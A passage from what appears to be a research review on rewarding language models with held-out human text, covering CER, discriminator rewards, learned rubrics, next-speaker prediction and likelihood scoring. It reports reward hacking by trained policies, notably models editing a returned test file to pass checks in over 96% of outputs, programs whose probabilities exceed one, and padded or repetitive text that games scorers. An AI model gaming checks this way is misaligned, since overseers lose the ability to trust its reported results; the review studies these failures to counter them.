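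Suppose there are two thoughts. After a careful one, the model answers 14 with probability 0.9 and 13 with probability 0.1. After a hasty one, those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6. The answer 14 then earns $(0.9\times0.9+0.3\times0.3)/1.2 = 0.75$, and 13 earns $(0.1\times0.9+0.6\times0.3)/0.7 = 0.39$.

A paraphrase can earn credit in the same way. If reasoning that ends in "No" could just as well end in "Quantum physics is not deterministic", the longer answer gets a share of the reward for the shorter one. But the formula does not distinguish a paraphrase from a common mistake. If a group contains one answer of 13 and no correct answer, training makes 13 more likely.

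Xiao and colleagues prove that the average CER over a policy's answers equals its average exact-match reward, so CER spreads the same total credit across more answers. They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics. CER had the highest average score of any single reward, ahead of exact match, hand-written rules, a trained verifier and VeriFree. On mathematics, it did about as well as hand-written rules.

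All these questions have short reference answers, and the formula gives reasons to doubt that the results would carry over to conversation. If a thought does little to determine what the other person says, the real reply has the same probability $c$ after every thought. The weighted average is then $c$ whatever reply the policy generates, so the policy learns nothing. If the thoughts do determine the reply, a long generated reply will usually be far more probable after the thought that produced it than after any other. The average then comes close to the reference's probability after that thought, which is VeriFree's reward, and it approaches zero on long texts for the same reason.

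CER also takes more computation in conversation. With 16 thoughts and 16 answers, it requires up to 272 probability calculations per question. Xiao and colleagues avoid many of these by scoring identical answers only once, but replies in open conversation are rarely identical.

### Reward models trained on mismatched continuations

Instead of comparing each reply with the real one, a model can learn from many real continuations what a good one looks like. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, did this with 11 million tokens of mathematical web text. They cut the text into pairs of a beginning $p_i$ and its continuation $r_i$, and trained a reward model $s$ to score each real continuation above those belonging to the other beginnings in the batch. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the training minimizes

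$$\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} -\log\sigma\big(s(p_i,r_i)-s(p_i,r_j)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. A batch of 32 pairs provides 992 comparisons, and nobody has to label any of them.

Trained this way, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models prefer better answers, and 16.1 points on its mathematics questions. The overall gain was only 0.8 points when Fan and colleagues cut the text only between sentences rather than in mid-sentence. They think the wrong continuations then came from unrelated passages, which made them too easy to reject.

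The benefit looks more modest in a test with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter policy solved 26.8% of MATH problems before training and 42.0% after training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model of this kind. But the policy still reached 39.9% when trained with the same reward model before that model had learned from any continuations. Learning from continuations therefore accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points. Policies trained with two reward models that had learned from curated preference data reached 41.9% and 43.9%.

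Fan and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of up to 32 solutions. With a reward model trained without a penalty on extreme scores, accuracy peaked at a small number of candidates and eventually fell below that of choosing at random. The penalty prevented this fall.

The wrong continuations in this training were all real web text taken from elsewhere. The reward model therefore learned to recognize text that fits a passage, but not to tell good text from a language model's plausible mistakes. The false claim that the pharmacy is open until eight fits the question much better than a sentence from another conversation would.

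Whether this is an anchored reward is also debatable, because the model scores a new reply using only the text so far and the reply itself, as did the classifier that chose BlenderBot's messages. Changing the real continuation after training would not change the score.

### Discriminators trained alongside the policy

A discriminator addresses plausible mistakes by learning from the policy's own text. It estimates the probability that an output came from the human examples rather than the policy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, keep training the discriminator as the policy changes. Their method, VARL, multiplies the discriminator's estimate $D$ by a correctness check, so the reward is $D$ for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one.

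If people produce a feature $z$ with frequency $h(z)$ and the policy with frequency $m(z)$, the best possible discriminator gives

$$D(z) = \frac{h(z)}{h(z)+m(z)}$$

In one experiment, about 10% of human stories had an ominous tone, but more than half of the stories from a policy trained only to win a judge's approval did. If half of the policy's stories were ominous, each of those would earn $0.1/0.6 = 0.17$ and any other story would earn $0.9/1.4 = 0.64$. Training would then make ominous stories rarer until their share matched the human 10%, when every story would earn 0.5. Unlike exact match, this reward does not favour the most common output or penalise a good reply for differing from the one a particular person gave.

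Damani and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model repaired faulty programs. VARL raised the share of repairs that passed all tests from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones. A policy trained on correctness alone did about as well on the tests but rewrote whole programs, despite instructions not to.

For stories, a judge's preference for the policy's story over a human one served as the correctness check. The win rate rose from 2% to 22% according to a different, stronger judge. Training on the judge's preference alone did slightly better, but 30% of the resulting stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. Only language models, not people, rated the stories.

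In the arithmetic task, the policy had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return its solution with an unchanged test file. The proxy reward came from running the solution against the returned file, so the policy could easily earn it by editing the test. Reinforcement learning on this reward led to cheating in more than 96% of outputs, even with a KL penalty. VARL reduced the rate to 1% and raised genuine accuracy from 20% to 60%. Cheating increased briefly around step 30 of VARL training, and Damani and colleagues suggest that it then became common enough for the discriminator to recognize.

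The examples for this task came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and 10% of them contained the same trick. A perfect discriminator would therefore favour cheating whenever the policy cheated less than 10% of the time. The policy's 1% cheating rate is lower than the theory predicts and might not last through longer training.

A discriminator may also learn to rely on a trivial feature. Damani and colleagues' discriminator relied heavily on length when it was given whole stories, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. They fixed this by giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead. With this change, the reward doesn't depend on anything the descriptions leave out.

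A fixed judge with a capped reward, like the one Wang and colleagues used, avoids the instability of training two models at once, but it cannot learn to recognize new patterns in the policy's output.

Researchers disagree about how much a discriminator can do without a correctness check. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the discriminator preserved the style of the examples but improved accuracy little. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), Cai and Provilkov trained a policy and a critic on expert answers alone and nearly matched reinforcement learning with a checker on a similar arithmetic task. They also report clear gains in poetry writing. Their critic reasons before it decides, which may help it detect errors as well as differences in style.

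Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, train the policy's completions to match real ones on average in their numerical features, without using a discriminator. In coding and translation, their method was as accurate as reinforcement learning with a checker and more accurate than SFT, and it predicted held-out text better than either. Damani and colleagues point out that the features stay fixed, so the method cannot adapt to differences between generated and real text that the features miss.

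### When the judge can no longer tell

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether LLM judges prefer expert writing. They removed one section from a published paper, had a model write a replacement of similar length, and asked judges to compare it with the original. The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. With rubric scoring, which used a list of criteria that another model had written for each paper, the model's version won every time. The rubrics rewarded coverage, so a section that restated the whole paper beat one whose author had left things out on purpose.

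The researchers' method, RL-XAR, learns better rubrics from the human texts. A language model repeatedly revises the instructions for writing rubrics to widen the gap between human and model scores. After several rounds, the average human score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded selective, economical writing. Well-written papers also outscored the model by more than badly written papers did, which suggests that the rubrics measure more than whether a person wrote the text.

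Li, Jin and colleagues then used the rubrics to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Scores are scaled so that human writing gets 10. One round of training on paper sections raised the model's score on that round's rubrics from 8.1 to 11.0. But its score fell from 10.4 to 7.0 on rubrics that the researchers later learned from its remaining faults, so it had improved on the listed criteria at the expense of others. Another round of training brought that score back to 10.4, and the score on a third set of rubrics, never used in training, rose from 8.4 to 9.6.

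In small blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's paper sections to the original model's by 16 to 2, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. This is strong evidence that the trained model writes better than the original, but the researchers had a stake in the method and did not compare the texts with human originals. Wikipedia articles improved much less, from 2.7 to 4.0, partly because the judge used in training was too weak for the task.

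The method is meant to stop when the rubrics no longer separate human from model text. In a separate experiment on stories, the researchers trained the rubric writer and the policy at the same time, and the rubrics came to score human and model stories equally. But an older, fixed set of rubrics still gave the policy 6.0, compared with 10 for human writers. Equal scores can therefore mean that the policy writes like people, or that the judge no longer detects the differences.

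The main story experiment, which used fixed rubrics, shows how large such differences can be. The rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but the average sentence grew from 13.4 words to 27.1, compared with 17.1 in the human stories. The generated stories also came to have fewer paragraphs and more semicolons than human writing. The judge's scores did not reflect these features, although they are easy to count.

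Li, Jin and colleagues therefore added a short program that compares such features with those of the real continuation, and multiplied the reward by its result. This part of the reward is anchored in the strict sense, because changing the real continuation would change the score. The average sentence shortened to 19.7 words, and the rubric score did not fall. Other habits hardly changed. For example, question and exclamation marks rose only from 0.23 to 0.32 per hundred words, compared with 1.11 in the human stories.

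## Predicting who speaks next

Rewarding a model for matching a real continuation requires a comparison that ignores unimportant differences, such as paraphrasing. The next speaker's name is easy to compare. When several people talk, the recording shows who spoke next, and a name has no paraphrases, so an exact match works without a judge.

In next-speaker prediction, the policy reads a transcript that gives the speaker of each utterance, then names the next speaker. It may write a chain of thought before answering. The reward is either 1 for the right name and 0 for a wrong one, or the scorer's log-probability for the right name. Neither version rewards a long or flattering answer. Any transcript that identifies its speakers already contains the labels, and the answer takes only a few tokens.

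### How little a name reveals

With $k$ candidates, the next speaker's name provides at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information, or 2 bits for four candidates. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A 15-token reply provides about 37 bits at the average log-probability that SFT reached in the dialogue experiment, although many of those bits concern wording, not meaning. If two people strictly alternate, the next speaker's name provides no information, so a model can't learn anything through this method from two-person dialogues like those in DailyDialog, or from most conversations with chatbots.

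Uneven odds reduce the information further. Suppose that after Anna speaks, Ben follows 70% of the time and Carla 30%, which gives 0.88 bits. A policy that answers "Ben" with probability $q$ is right on average

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

of the time. Honest sampling, with $q = 0.7$, earns 0.58, and always answering "Ben" earns 0.70. Training on accuracy therefore teaches the commonest label. Once the policy gives that answer every time, all the samples in a GRPO group earn the same reward, so nothing in training can bring Carla back. If a developer used this policy to run a group conversation, Carla would never get to speak after Anna.

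A log score trains the model to forecast the true odds, for the same reason it does with whole replies. Forecasting the true odds scores −0.61 on average, while a forecast of 90% for Ben averages −0.76 and certainty about Ben averages −∞.

### Accuracy and its baselines

Early results were poor. *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (Inoue, Lala and colleagues, January 2025) tested GPT-4o on three-person discussions in Japanese, giving it five turns of context. It named the next speaker correctly 46.0% of the time, while guessing between the other two people would be right 50% of the time. The test covered fewer than 400 turns, so the shortfall could easily be chance. The task was hard partly because speakers addressed a particular person in only about a fifth of the turns.

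*Next Speaker Prediction for Multi-Speaker Dialogue with Large Language Models* (Hilgert and Niehues, 2025) compared Llama models with simple rules on three collections of dialogue. The first is the AMI corpus, which contains recordings of four-person design meetings where speakers often produce several utterances in a row. Most of the later studies also use it. The other two are dinner-party talk among four people and written fantasy role-play among three. The table gives the percentage of next speakers predicted correctly.

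| Method | Meetings | Dinner party | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same speaker again | 33.4 | 19.3 | 8.9 |
| A random other speaker | 22.1 | 26.6 | 45.9 |
| Llama 70B, no training on the task | 35.8 | 33.0 | 52.1 |
| Llama 8B, trained on meetings and role-play | 47.9 | 38.5 | 59.9 |
| Llama 8B, trained on role-play only | 24.1 | 28.3 | 60.1 |
| People (samples of 55 to 91 utterances) | 30.9 | 33.2 | 48.7 |

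On the meetings, the untrained 70-billion-parameter model was only 2.4 points better than a rule that always names the current speaker. People did slightly worse than this rule on their sample. They worked from the transcript alone, and the meetings contain short utterances such as "Yeah" that seem to come at random.

Training on both collections helped everywhere, including on the dinner-party talk, which was not in the training data. Training on role-play alone lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the meetings from 34.9% to 24.1%, close to picking another speaker at random. In the role-play, the same person speaks twice in a row only 9% of the time, so the model had probably learned that the speaker always changes. In the meetings, that is wrong for a third of the utterances.

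A model's accuracy can also rise while it agrees less with people about who might plausibly speak next. Hilgert and Niehues measured how often a model's answer on the meeting sample matched one given by at least three of ten annotators. Training on meetings and role-play reduced this rate from 66.7% to 54.8%, although accuracy rose. They suggest that the model had adapted to patterns specific to the meeting corpus. On the dinner-party talk, agreement rose from 55.2% to 62.0%.

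In June 2026, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* that language models predicted the next speaker better than both people and conventional classifiers on ten AMI meetings. They scored predictions only where the speaker changed, and a model could name several candidates. The F1 score they used combines precision (the share of named people who did speak next) with recall (the share of actual next speakers who were named). Qwen3-14B scored 51.1 from the transcript alone. The best conventional classifier, which saw only simple text features and the previous speaker, scored 40.3. The paper's baseline for guessing is 25.0.

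This baseline is too low for a score that permits several answers. A model that names all three other participants every time has a recall of 100% and a precision of 33.3%, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.333}{1 + 0.333} = 0.50.$$

That is only about one point below Qwen's result and well above every classifier's. If F1 were used as a training reward, a policy could exploit it by covering every possibility, as it could with the completeness grade in the dialogue experiment.

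The comparison with people is stronger evidence. On a subset of 347 utterances, people scored 60.1, Qwen3-14B scored higher, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also received sound and video, scored 57.7, about level with people. The twelve participants were not native speakers of English, and they had to remember the earlier conversation while the models could read it. Without the earlier turns, Qwen's score on all ten meetings fell from 51.1 to 36.9. Adding labels for where the current speaker was looking raised it to 67.7. A transcript evidently leaves out much of what determines who speaks next, and where the next speaker depends on that missing information, a policy trained on transcripts can learn only the odds.

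### Deciding whether to speak

An assistant in a group conversation controls only its own turns, so Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Speak or Stay Silent*, ask at each pause whether each listener speaks next. Their March 2026 benchmark contains about 120,000 such decisions from AMI meetings, *Friends* scripts and company earnings calls. They average the accuracy on cases where the person spoke with the accuracy on cases where the person stayed silent, so a model that always chooses to speak scores 50%.

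The best untrained model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 64.5% on the earnings calls. SFT on the recorded decisions raised scores by as many as 23 points, and one 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral rose from 48.9% to 72.3% on the meetings. On a sample from *Friends*, three people scored between 60% and 66%. The results for different kinds of decision, all from *Friends*, are more informative than these averages.

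| What the person did | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People | Mistral 7B after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke after someone addressed them | 82.5% | 82.7% | 98.1% |
| Spoke as part of the exchange, without being addressed | 80.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| Stayed silent as a bystander | 86.7% | 78.3% | 76.7% |
| Stayed silent although mentioned or involved | 34.1% | 27.7% | 77.8% |

Gemini and the human annotators usually expected a person to speak if the conversation involved them. A mention of someone's name is therefore a likely shortcut, and it fails when people talk about someone without talking to them. But some failures in the last row are not the model's mistakes. In one published example, Chandler urges Joey to work something out faster, Joey gasps, and Chandler has the next line. The recorded label is silence, although a spoken reply from Joey would have been natural. When speaking and staying silent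 are both reasonable, a label that records what one person did is a poor standard for what an assistant should do.

After SFT, the Mistral model told the second row's cases from the fourth's far better than people did. If a rule couldn't distinguish them, its accuracies on the two rows would add up to 100%. People's added up to 107% and the trained model's to 130%. The model may have learned the rhythm of a sitcom script or seen some of the answers in training. Bhagtani and colleagues describe splitting the data by category but do not mention keeping all the examples from a scene in the same split. If they didn't, a training example taken from one line later would have contained the answer to a test question.

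### Training on recorded turn-taking

In *Langitudinal Bilingual Dataset for Modeling Multi-Party Social Dynamics*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of whether this skill improves conversation. They recorded the project meetings of 12 student teams over a semester, collecting 75,971 utterances in Korean and English. They then used SFT to train the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to predict the next speaker.

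The model predicted the next speaker correctly 64.5% of the time on two teams whose meetings were not in the training data. A baseline that uses only how often one speaker follows another was right about 50.7% of the time, so the order of speakers alone accounts for most of the accuracy. Strong commercial models did about as well without any training on the task. Fine-tuning improved the models' predictions of who speaks next, but people generally found the utterances written by the original models more natural and coherent than those written by the fine-tuned ones.

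Spoken dialogue offers a richer signal, because a recording also shows when people start, pause and interrupt. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, took short segments from recorded two-person conversations and used GRPO to train Moshi and PersonaPlex, two models that can listen and speak at the same time. The model hears one person's side of a segment and produces the other side. It earns a reward for

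- staying silent where the real listener let the speaker pause,
- starting promptly where the real listener took the turn,
- making short sounds such as "mm-hm" close to the moments when the real listener did,
- responding promptly when the user interrupts.

Only the "mm-hm" reward compares the model's timing with a real person's. For pauses and turns, the recording determines which rule is used to score the model. The turn-taking reward, for example, is higher when the model starts sooner, even if the real listener waited.

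The rewards have to balance one another. After training on telephone conversations, Moshi spoke during 42% of pauses in natural recordings, down from 53%, and took its turn 97% of the time when the user had finished, up from 74%. Trained without the pause segments, the model learned to speak at every opportunity and interrupted 74% of pauses, and it became hesitant when trained without the turn-taking segments. A reward for prompt replies alone would therefore have produced more prompt replies while making the model unpleasant to talk to.

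The researchers added a reward from an LLM judge to protect the content of replies. GPT-4o rated the relevance of Moshi's replies after interruptions at 3.58 out of 5 with this reward and 3.05 without it, compared with 3.44 for the untrained model. This supports the concern that turn-taking rewards do not improve what a model says, although all the evaluations were automatic.

PersonaPlex scored lower on safety tasks after training on the telephone conversations. Ohashi and colleagues suspect that the callers' friendly, cooperative style made it less likely to refuse. Training on a second collection of both improvised and natural conversations did not lower safety scores.

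A measurement can also replace the speaker label. Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues (2026), in *BEARING*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to name the person who is speaking now, not the next one, from video frames and a transcript. Their reward is

$$r = s - (c - s)^2$$

where $s$ is 1 if the named person sits within 25 degrees of the direction a microphone array measured for the sound, and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the model's stated confidence. The policy cannot change this measurement, so the reward is anchored in the same way as one based on reference text.

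The squared term is another way to avoid the problem with accuracy. In the earlier example, a policy that names Ben with a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while one that names him with complete confidence earns 0.40. The policy still earns the most by naming Ben every time, but it also learns to state the right odds.

Training with GRPO on this reward raised accuracy from 51.5% to 64.5%, compared with 59.9% for a reward based on the model's evaluation of its own answers. The measured direction identified the true speaker in only about 70% of the training utterances, so a noisy anchor can still be useful. Self-evaluation did better in one of the three runs.

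The same models also had to name the person or group being addressed. A separate classifier estimates the probability $p(a)$ that $a$ is the addressee of an utterance, and policies rewarded with this probability learned to answer "group", the most common label. Lobandi and colleagues therefore use $\log p(a) - 0.6\log \bar p(a)$ as the reward, where $\bar p(a)$ is the classifier's average probability for that answer, and limit the result to between −2 and 2. When they trained with DPO, the policy answered "group" 55 to 58% of the time, compared with 98% under self-evaluation.

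The correction can also go too far. Suppose the classifier gives Ben 70% and Carla 30% on average, but 55% and 45% for a particular utterance. The formula then scores Ben at −0.38 and Carla at −0.08, so it favours Carla although Ben is still more likely.

None of these studies rewards a language model for naming the next speaker and then tests whether it has become better at conversation in general. Lee and colleagues come closest, but they use supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and their human ratings are evidence against an improvement. Ohashi and colleagues report better multi-turn conversations, but they also rewarded content, so the improvement can't be attributed to turn-taking alone.

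### Why the skill may not carry over

Someone in a meeting asks, "Ben, did the supplier reply?" A policy that predicts Ben will speak next gets the full reward, even if it would then have him say something unrelated to the question. Its chain of thought could reach that prediction by working out what Ben knows and why the question matters to him, or by relying only on the mention of his name. Training reinforces both methods equally, and relying on the name is probably easier to learn.

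Subtracting the log-probability that a baseline shown only the order of speakers gives the right name would not remove the shortcuts. This value is the same for every sample at a given point in the transcript, so GRPO would cancel it, as it does with likelihood lift. Training only at points where the order of speakers leaves the answer uncertain should work better, much as RPT leaves out tokens that are easy to guess. These points must be chosen by the baseline's uncertainty rather than its mistakes, because if training used only the points where the baseline's first guess was wrong, the policy would learn never to make that guess.

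A more basic problem arises if the policy also writes the conversation. Suppose Anna asked Ben a question in the recording and he answered, but the policy has her ask Carla instead. If the label still comes from the recording, the policy gets no reward for predicting Carla, even though that prediction is correct for the conversation it wrote. If the label comes from a simulation in which other models play Ben and Carla, the policy can end every turn with "What do you think, Carla?" and then predict Carla. Its accuracy would approach 100%, and the conversation would become little more than speakers calling on each other by name. The reward would no longer be anchored, because the policy would control the text that determines the answer.

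Keeping the reward fully tied to recorded text means predicting from the real transcript at every step and letting the policy write only hidden thoughts. The policy then never has to deal with the effects of its own words. The speech experiment is a compromise, because the model produces its own side of the conversation while the user's side stays as recorded. The recorded user interrupts at the same moment whatever the model is saying, even if the interruption makes no sense. Short segments limit how mismatched the two sides can become. In live conversations with an automated partner, both trained models took turns more smoothly than the originals in nearly every test, so what they learned from the segments carried over to conversations that their own words affected.

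## How rewards based on held-out text can still fail

A policy cannot change a recorded continuation, but its reward still depends on the model that computes the continuation's probability and on whether the recorded text is worth predicting.

### What the scorer lacks

The policy writes its thought after reading only the context, so the thought adds no information about the continuation beyond what the context contains. A scorer that read the same context and used it perfectly would gain nothing from the thought. *BOW* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about the next word, proves this and warns that such a scorer can bypass the policy's reasoning.

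A thought therefore earns a reward only if it supplies something that an imperfect scorer lacks. Designers hope it will supply reasoning, but if the scorer is given less of the document than the policy is, the thought can also earn a reward by copying the missing part or by indicating what kind of text comes next, such as a page full of formulas. These shortcuts improve the scorer's predictions, so they count as reward hacking only if the designers wanted the policy to work out what comes next.

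When the policy is also the scorer, training can make the thoughts unnecessary, as it did in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments on proofs. The model can also memorize texts it trains on repeatedly, so a rising reward on those texts means little until someone checks it on new ones.

A policy should never control how the probabilities are computed. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, trained models to write programs that define a probability distribution, and rewarded them for the probability that their programs gave to real data. Within the first few steps of both training runs, the models discovered programs whose probabilities don't add up to 1. The proof that honest forecasts earn the most only holds when they do. If people answer a question yes 60% of the time, a program that gives both yes and no a probability of 0.9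 gets an average log score of −0.11, compared with −0.67 for the honest forecast. Karwowski and colleagues prevent this by restricting the programming language. A policy that only writes thoughts cannot use the exploit, because a language model's next-token probabilities always add up to 1.

A different weakness of a frozen copy of the policy is that it stays the same while the policy's thoughts change. *NOVER* (2025) reports that, with a frozen scorer, thoughts grew into long, garbled text in some runs and shrank to a keyword, such as the problem's academic field, in others. Moving the scorer a tenth of the way towards the current policy every 100 steps helped a great deal, but the thoughts still sometimes grew out of control. Training became stable only when the researchers also rewarded short thoughts that predicted better than longer ones and gave no reward to badly formatted outputs.

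The paper blames the mismatch between the scorer and the policy, but the reward formula may be partly at fault. It measures perplexity as

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\log q(y\mid x,z)}{T\,(1+\log |z|)}\right)$$

where $T$ is the length of the reference answer, $|z|$ the length of the thought, and lower values are better. Suppose the answer has a log-probability of −1.2 per token whatever the thought contains. A thought of 100 tokens then scores 1.24 and one of 1,000 tokens scores 1.16, so padding alone improves the score. This could explain the long, garbled thoughts, though not the keywords.

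A separate scoring model is less likely to share the policy's blind spots, and researchers can use it to compare several policies on one scale. A policy can still learn to exploit the scoring model's errors, but researchers can test for the more obvious exploits before training.

### Forecasts compared with copied context

In *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, Ranard (2026) ran such a test on 1,363 equations from 138 recent physics and mathematics papers. He hid the last 50 to 400 characters of each equation and had a model forecast them from the visible part and the 10,000 characters before the equation. A separate scorer, either Qwen3-8B or the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, then computed the probability of the true ending. Its input included the equation as completed by the forecast, followed by the visible part again, but not the forecaster's private reasoning.

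Because the scorer sees much less of the paper than the forecaster does, a policy could raise its score by filling the forecast with nearby text. Ranard therefore credits a forecast only if it helps more than an equal budget of recent text from the paper. Forecasts from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 nano all passed this test under both scorers. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 beat the copied text by 0.201 per token with Qwen as the scorer and 0.170 with Kimi. GPT-5.4 nano's best results were 0.108 and 0.076. (These figures use a clipped log-probability.)

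Ranard then made the control harder to beat by fine-tuning Qwen to predict equation endings from recent text alone and testing it on other papers. Fine-tuning changes the scorer itself, while a forecast can prime the scorer only by changing its input, so this control should cover most of what generic priming could achieve. The table shows how much each kind of help raised the score per token.

| What the scorer was given | Gain over no help | Equations |
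|---|---|---|
| Recent text, same budget | 0.096 | 731 |
| Recent text, three times the budget | 0.164 | 731 |
| Recent text, with a fine-tuned scorer | 0.200 | 220 |
| GPT-5.5's forecast | 0.298 | 731 |
| The true ending | 0.569 | 731 |

On the 220 equations that allow a direct comparison, GPT-5.5's forecasts beat the fine-tuned scorer by 0.082 (standard error 0.013), but GPT-5.4 nano's did not. The nano forecasts may still contain real information, because the scorer used on them was not fine-tuned, but a policy could score as high through context and priming alone. The score is therefore least trustworthy for weak policies, and so at the start of training, when most policies are weak.

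Ranard did not run reinforcement learning or test strings optimized against the scorer. GPT-5.5 wrote forecasts because he asked for them, but it might write something else after thousands of updates that reinforced whatever raised the score. His controls also did not include text that combines a real forecast with a trick aimed at a particular scorer.

He argues that there is limited room for such tricks. GPT-5.5's forecasts already came within 0.10 of the maximum score on 16.3% of the equations, and a string with no information about the particular ending should not get that close. This is a good argument against tricks that replace a forecast, but a weaker one against tricks added to a forecast, because the average forecast still earned 0.271 less than the true ending.

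### Training and searching against a frozen scorer

Gurung and Lapata used reinforcement learning with a frozen scorer in their work on chapter plans, but they did not look for strings that exploit the scorer. Renard, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) came closest to such a search in *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training*. They gave a policy the first 8 tokens of a story and a later passage of 64 tokens, and had it write 8 tokens to connect them. The reward was the log-probability that a frozen copy of the same model, Qwen3-14B, gave to the connecting text and the later passage together.

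After 8,000 steps of GRPO, the policy's best attempt out of eight only repeated the opening for 19 of 30 prompts. One story began "I live in Astoria, Oregon," and continued with a passage about gloomy weather. In all eight attempts to connect them, the policy wrote "I live in Astoria, Oregon," again, so every attempt received the same reward and GRPO had nothing to learn from. The repetition scored −199.0, while "a small town with a lot of rain" would have scored −174.1, so the policy had converged on predictable text that was far from the best available. Renard and colleagues report that training eventually gets past this phase.

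They also searched for better strings with a technique from jailbreaking, the practice of finding inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. They used the scorer's gradient to estimate how replacing any one token with another would change the reward, tried the most promising replacements, and trained on those that actually scored higher. This raised the average best score from −181.5 to −172.8, which shows that a frozen scorer gives high scores to strings that ordinary sampling takes much longer to find.

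Most of the strings in the published examples were sensible, but the set-up discouraged nonsense because the reward included the probability of the connecting text and the search considered only tokens that the policy gave a probability above 1 in 10,000. Ranard's reward includes neither safeguard. Even when the reward counted the connecting text's own probability, ordinary GRPO's best result for one story included "there lived a curious kiwi named" followed directly by "and learning new things every day!" The broken join makes only a token or two less likely, and high probabilities in the rest of the passage can offset that.

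Rewarding a policy for the probability of its own text can make that text repetitive. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), researchers trained a policy to follow instructions that a program can check, and added a bonus for responses to which a fixed earlier model assigned high probability. The average log-probability of the responses rose from −1.50 to −0.68 per token, but their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The responses grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the share of unique pairs of neighbouring tokens fell from 71% to 18%. The bonus involved no reference text, so the policy could earn it by writing predictable text.

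### The price of clipping

Ranard's score counts no token's log-probability as lower than −2:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(\log q(y_t),\,-2\big)$$

Clipping the values matters because a nearly correct forecast can otherwise score very badly. Suppose an equation ends in X + A + B and the forecast is X + B + A, which is mathematically the same. Once the real text matches the forecast's "X +", the scorer assigns a very high probability to B and an extremely low one to A, the real next token. A few such tokens can outweigh all the others. Without clipping, GPT-5.4 nano's best forecasts scored 0.048 per token worse than copied context under Qwen, but with clipping they scored 0.108 better. GPT-5.5's forecasts scored better than copied context either way.

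But clipping breaks the proof that honest forecasts earn the most. Every probability below $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%, now costs the same. Suppose one token follows 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. An honest forecast averages

$$0.95\log 0.95 + 0.05\times(-2) = -0.149$$

while a forecast that is falsely certain of the likelier token averages

$$0.95\times 0 + 0.05\times(-2) = -0.100.$$

Without clipping, the forecast that matches the true probabilities scores −0.199 on average, and the one that gives a single token all the probability scores −∞. With clipping and two possible tokens, giving the likelier token all the probability scores higher on average whenever its true chance is above about 69%. With clipping and ten equally likely tokens, the forecast that matches the true probabilities averages −2, and giving one token all the probability averages −1.8.

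A policy can influence the scorer's confidence through its wording, even if it doesn't state probabilities, as Ranard's forecasters don't. A forecast that presents one ending as fact will usually increase the scorer's confidence more than a forecast that mentions alternatives. A conversational policy trained on clipped scores could therefore learn to commit to a single reply where people would reply in many different ways.

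The two smoother rules that Ranard tested have the same flaw. They replace each token's loss, $-\log q$, with its square root or with the logarithm of one plus the loss. When the true odds are 95 to 5, both rules give a 99% forecast a better average score than the honest 95% forecast.

This matters less in a benchmark, where nobody trains on the score, and most of the softened rules ranked the three models in the same order. But clipping can still change a result, as it did in a further experiment on prose, where Ranard compared a scorer fine-tuned to use forecasts with one fine-tuned to use only recent context. The scorer that used forecasts did better on clipped scores, most clearly for short targets, but not on unclipped ones.

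For training, the quadratic score $2q(y)-\sum_v q(v)^2$, where the sum covers every possible token, limits the penalty without rewarding false certainty. In the example, honest probabilities score 0.905 on average, and claiming certainty scores 0.900. However, the quadratic score loses the logarithm's strong learning signal on unlikely text.

### Memorized text and AI-written text

A language model may have read the held-out continuation during pretraining. If the scorer has memorized the passage, the policy's thought can add almost nothing. If only the policy has memorized it, the policy can recite it. In Ranard's experiment, supplying the true ending raised the score nearly twice as much as GPT-5.5's forecasts did, so reciting a memorized passage would be the easiest way to earn a high reward. When the scorer is a copy of the policy, a thought that names the book or its author might help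 the scorer recall the text, and training would then reinforce recall instead of reasoning.

Ranard used recent papers to reduce this risk. He also excluded 17 equations whose endings appeared word for word in the preceding text. A training run would need a much larger supply of new text, and would have to stop reusing it before the policy memorized it. Comparing the lift on texts from before and after the model's pretraining cutoff would be a useful check.

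Newer text is less likely to be memorized but more likely to have been written by another language model. Ranard acknowledges that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 drafted some of the prose in his paper, so a later benchmark made from papers like his would partly test how well one model predicts another. Some research datasets are AI-written by design. The stories that Renard and colleagues used come from Cosmopedia, which a language model generated, and an older OpenAI model wrote most of the responses in the Alpaca dataset.

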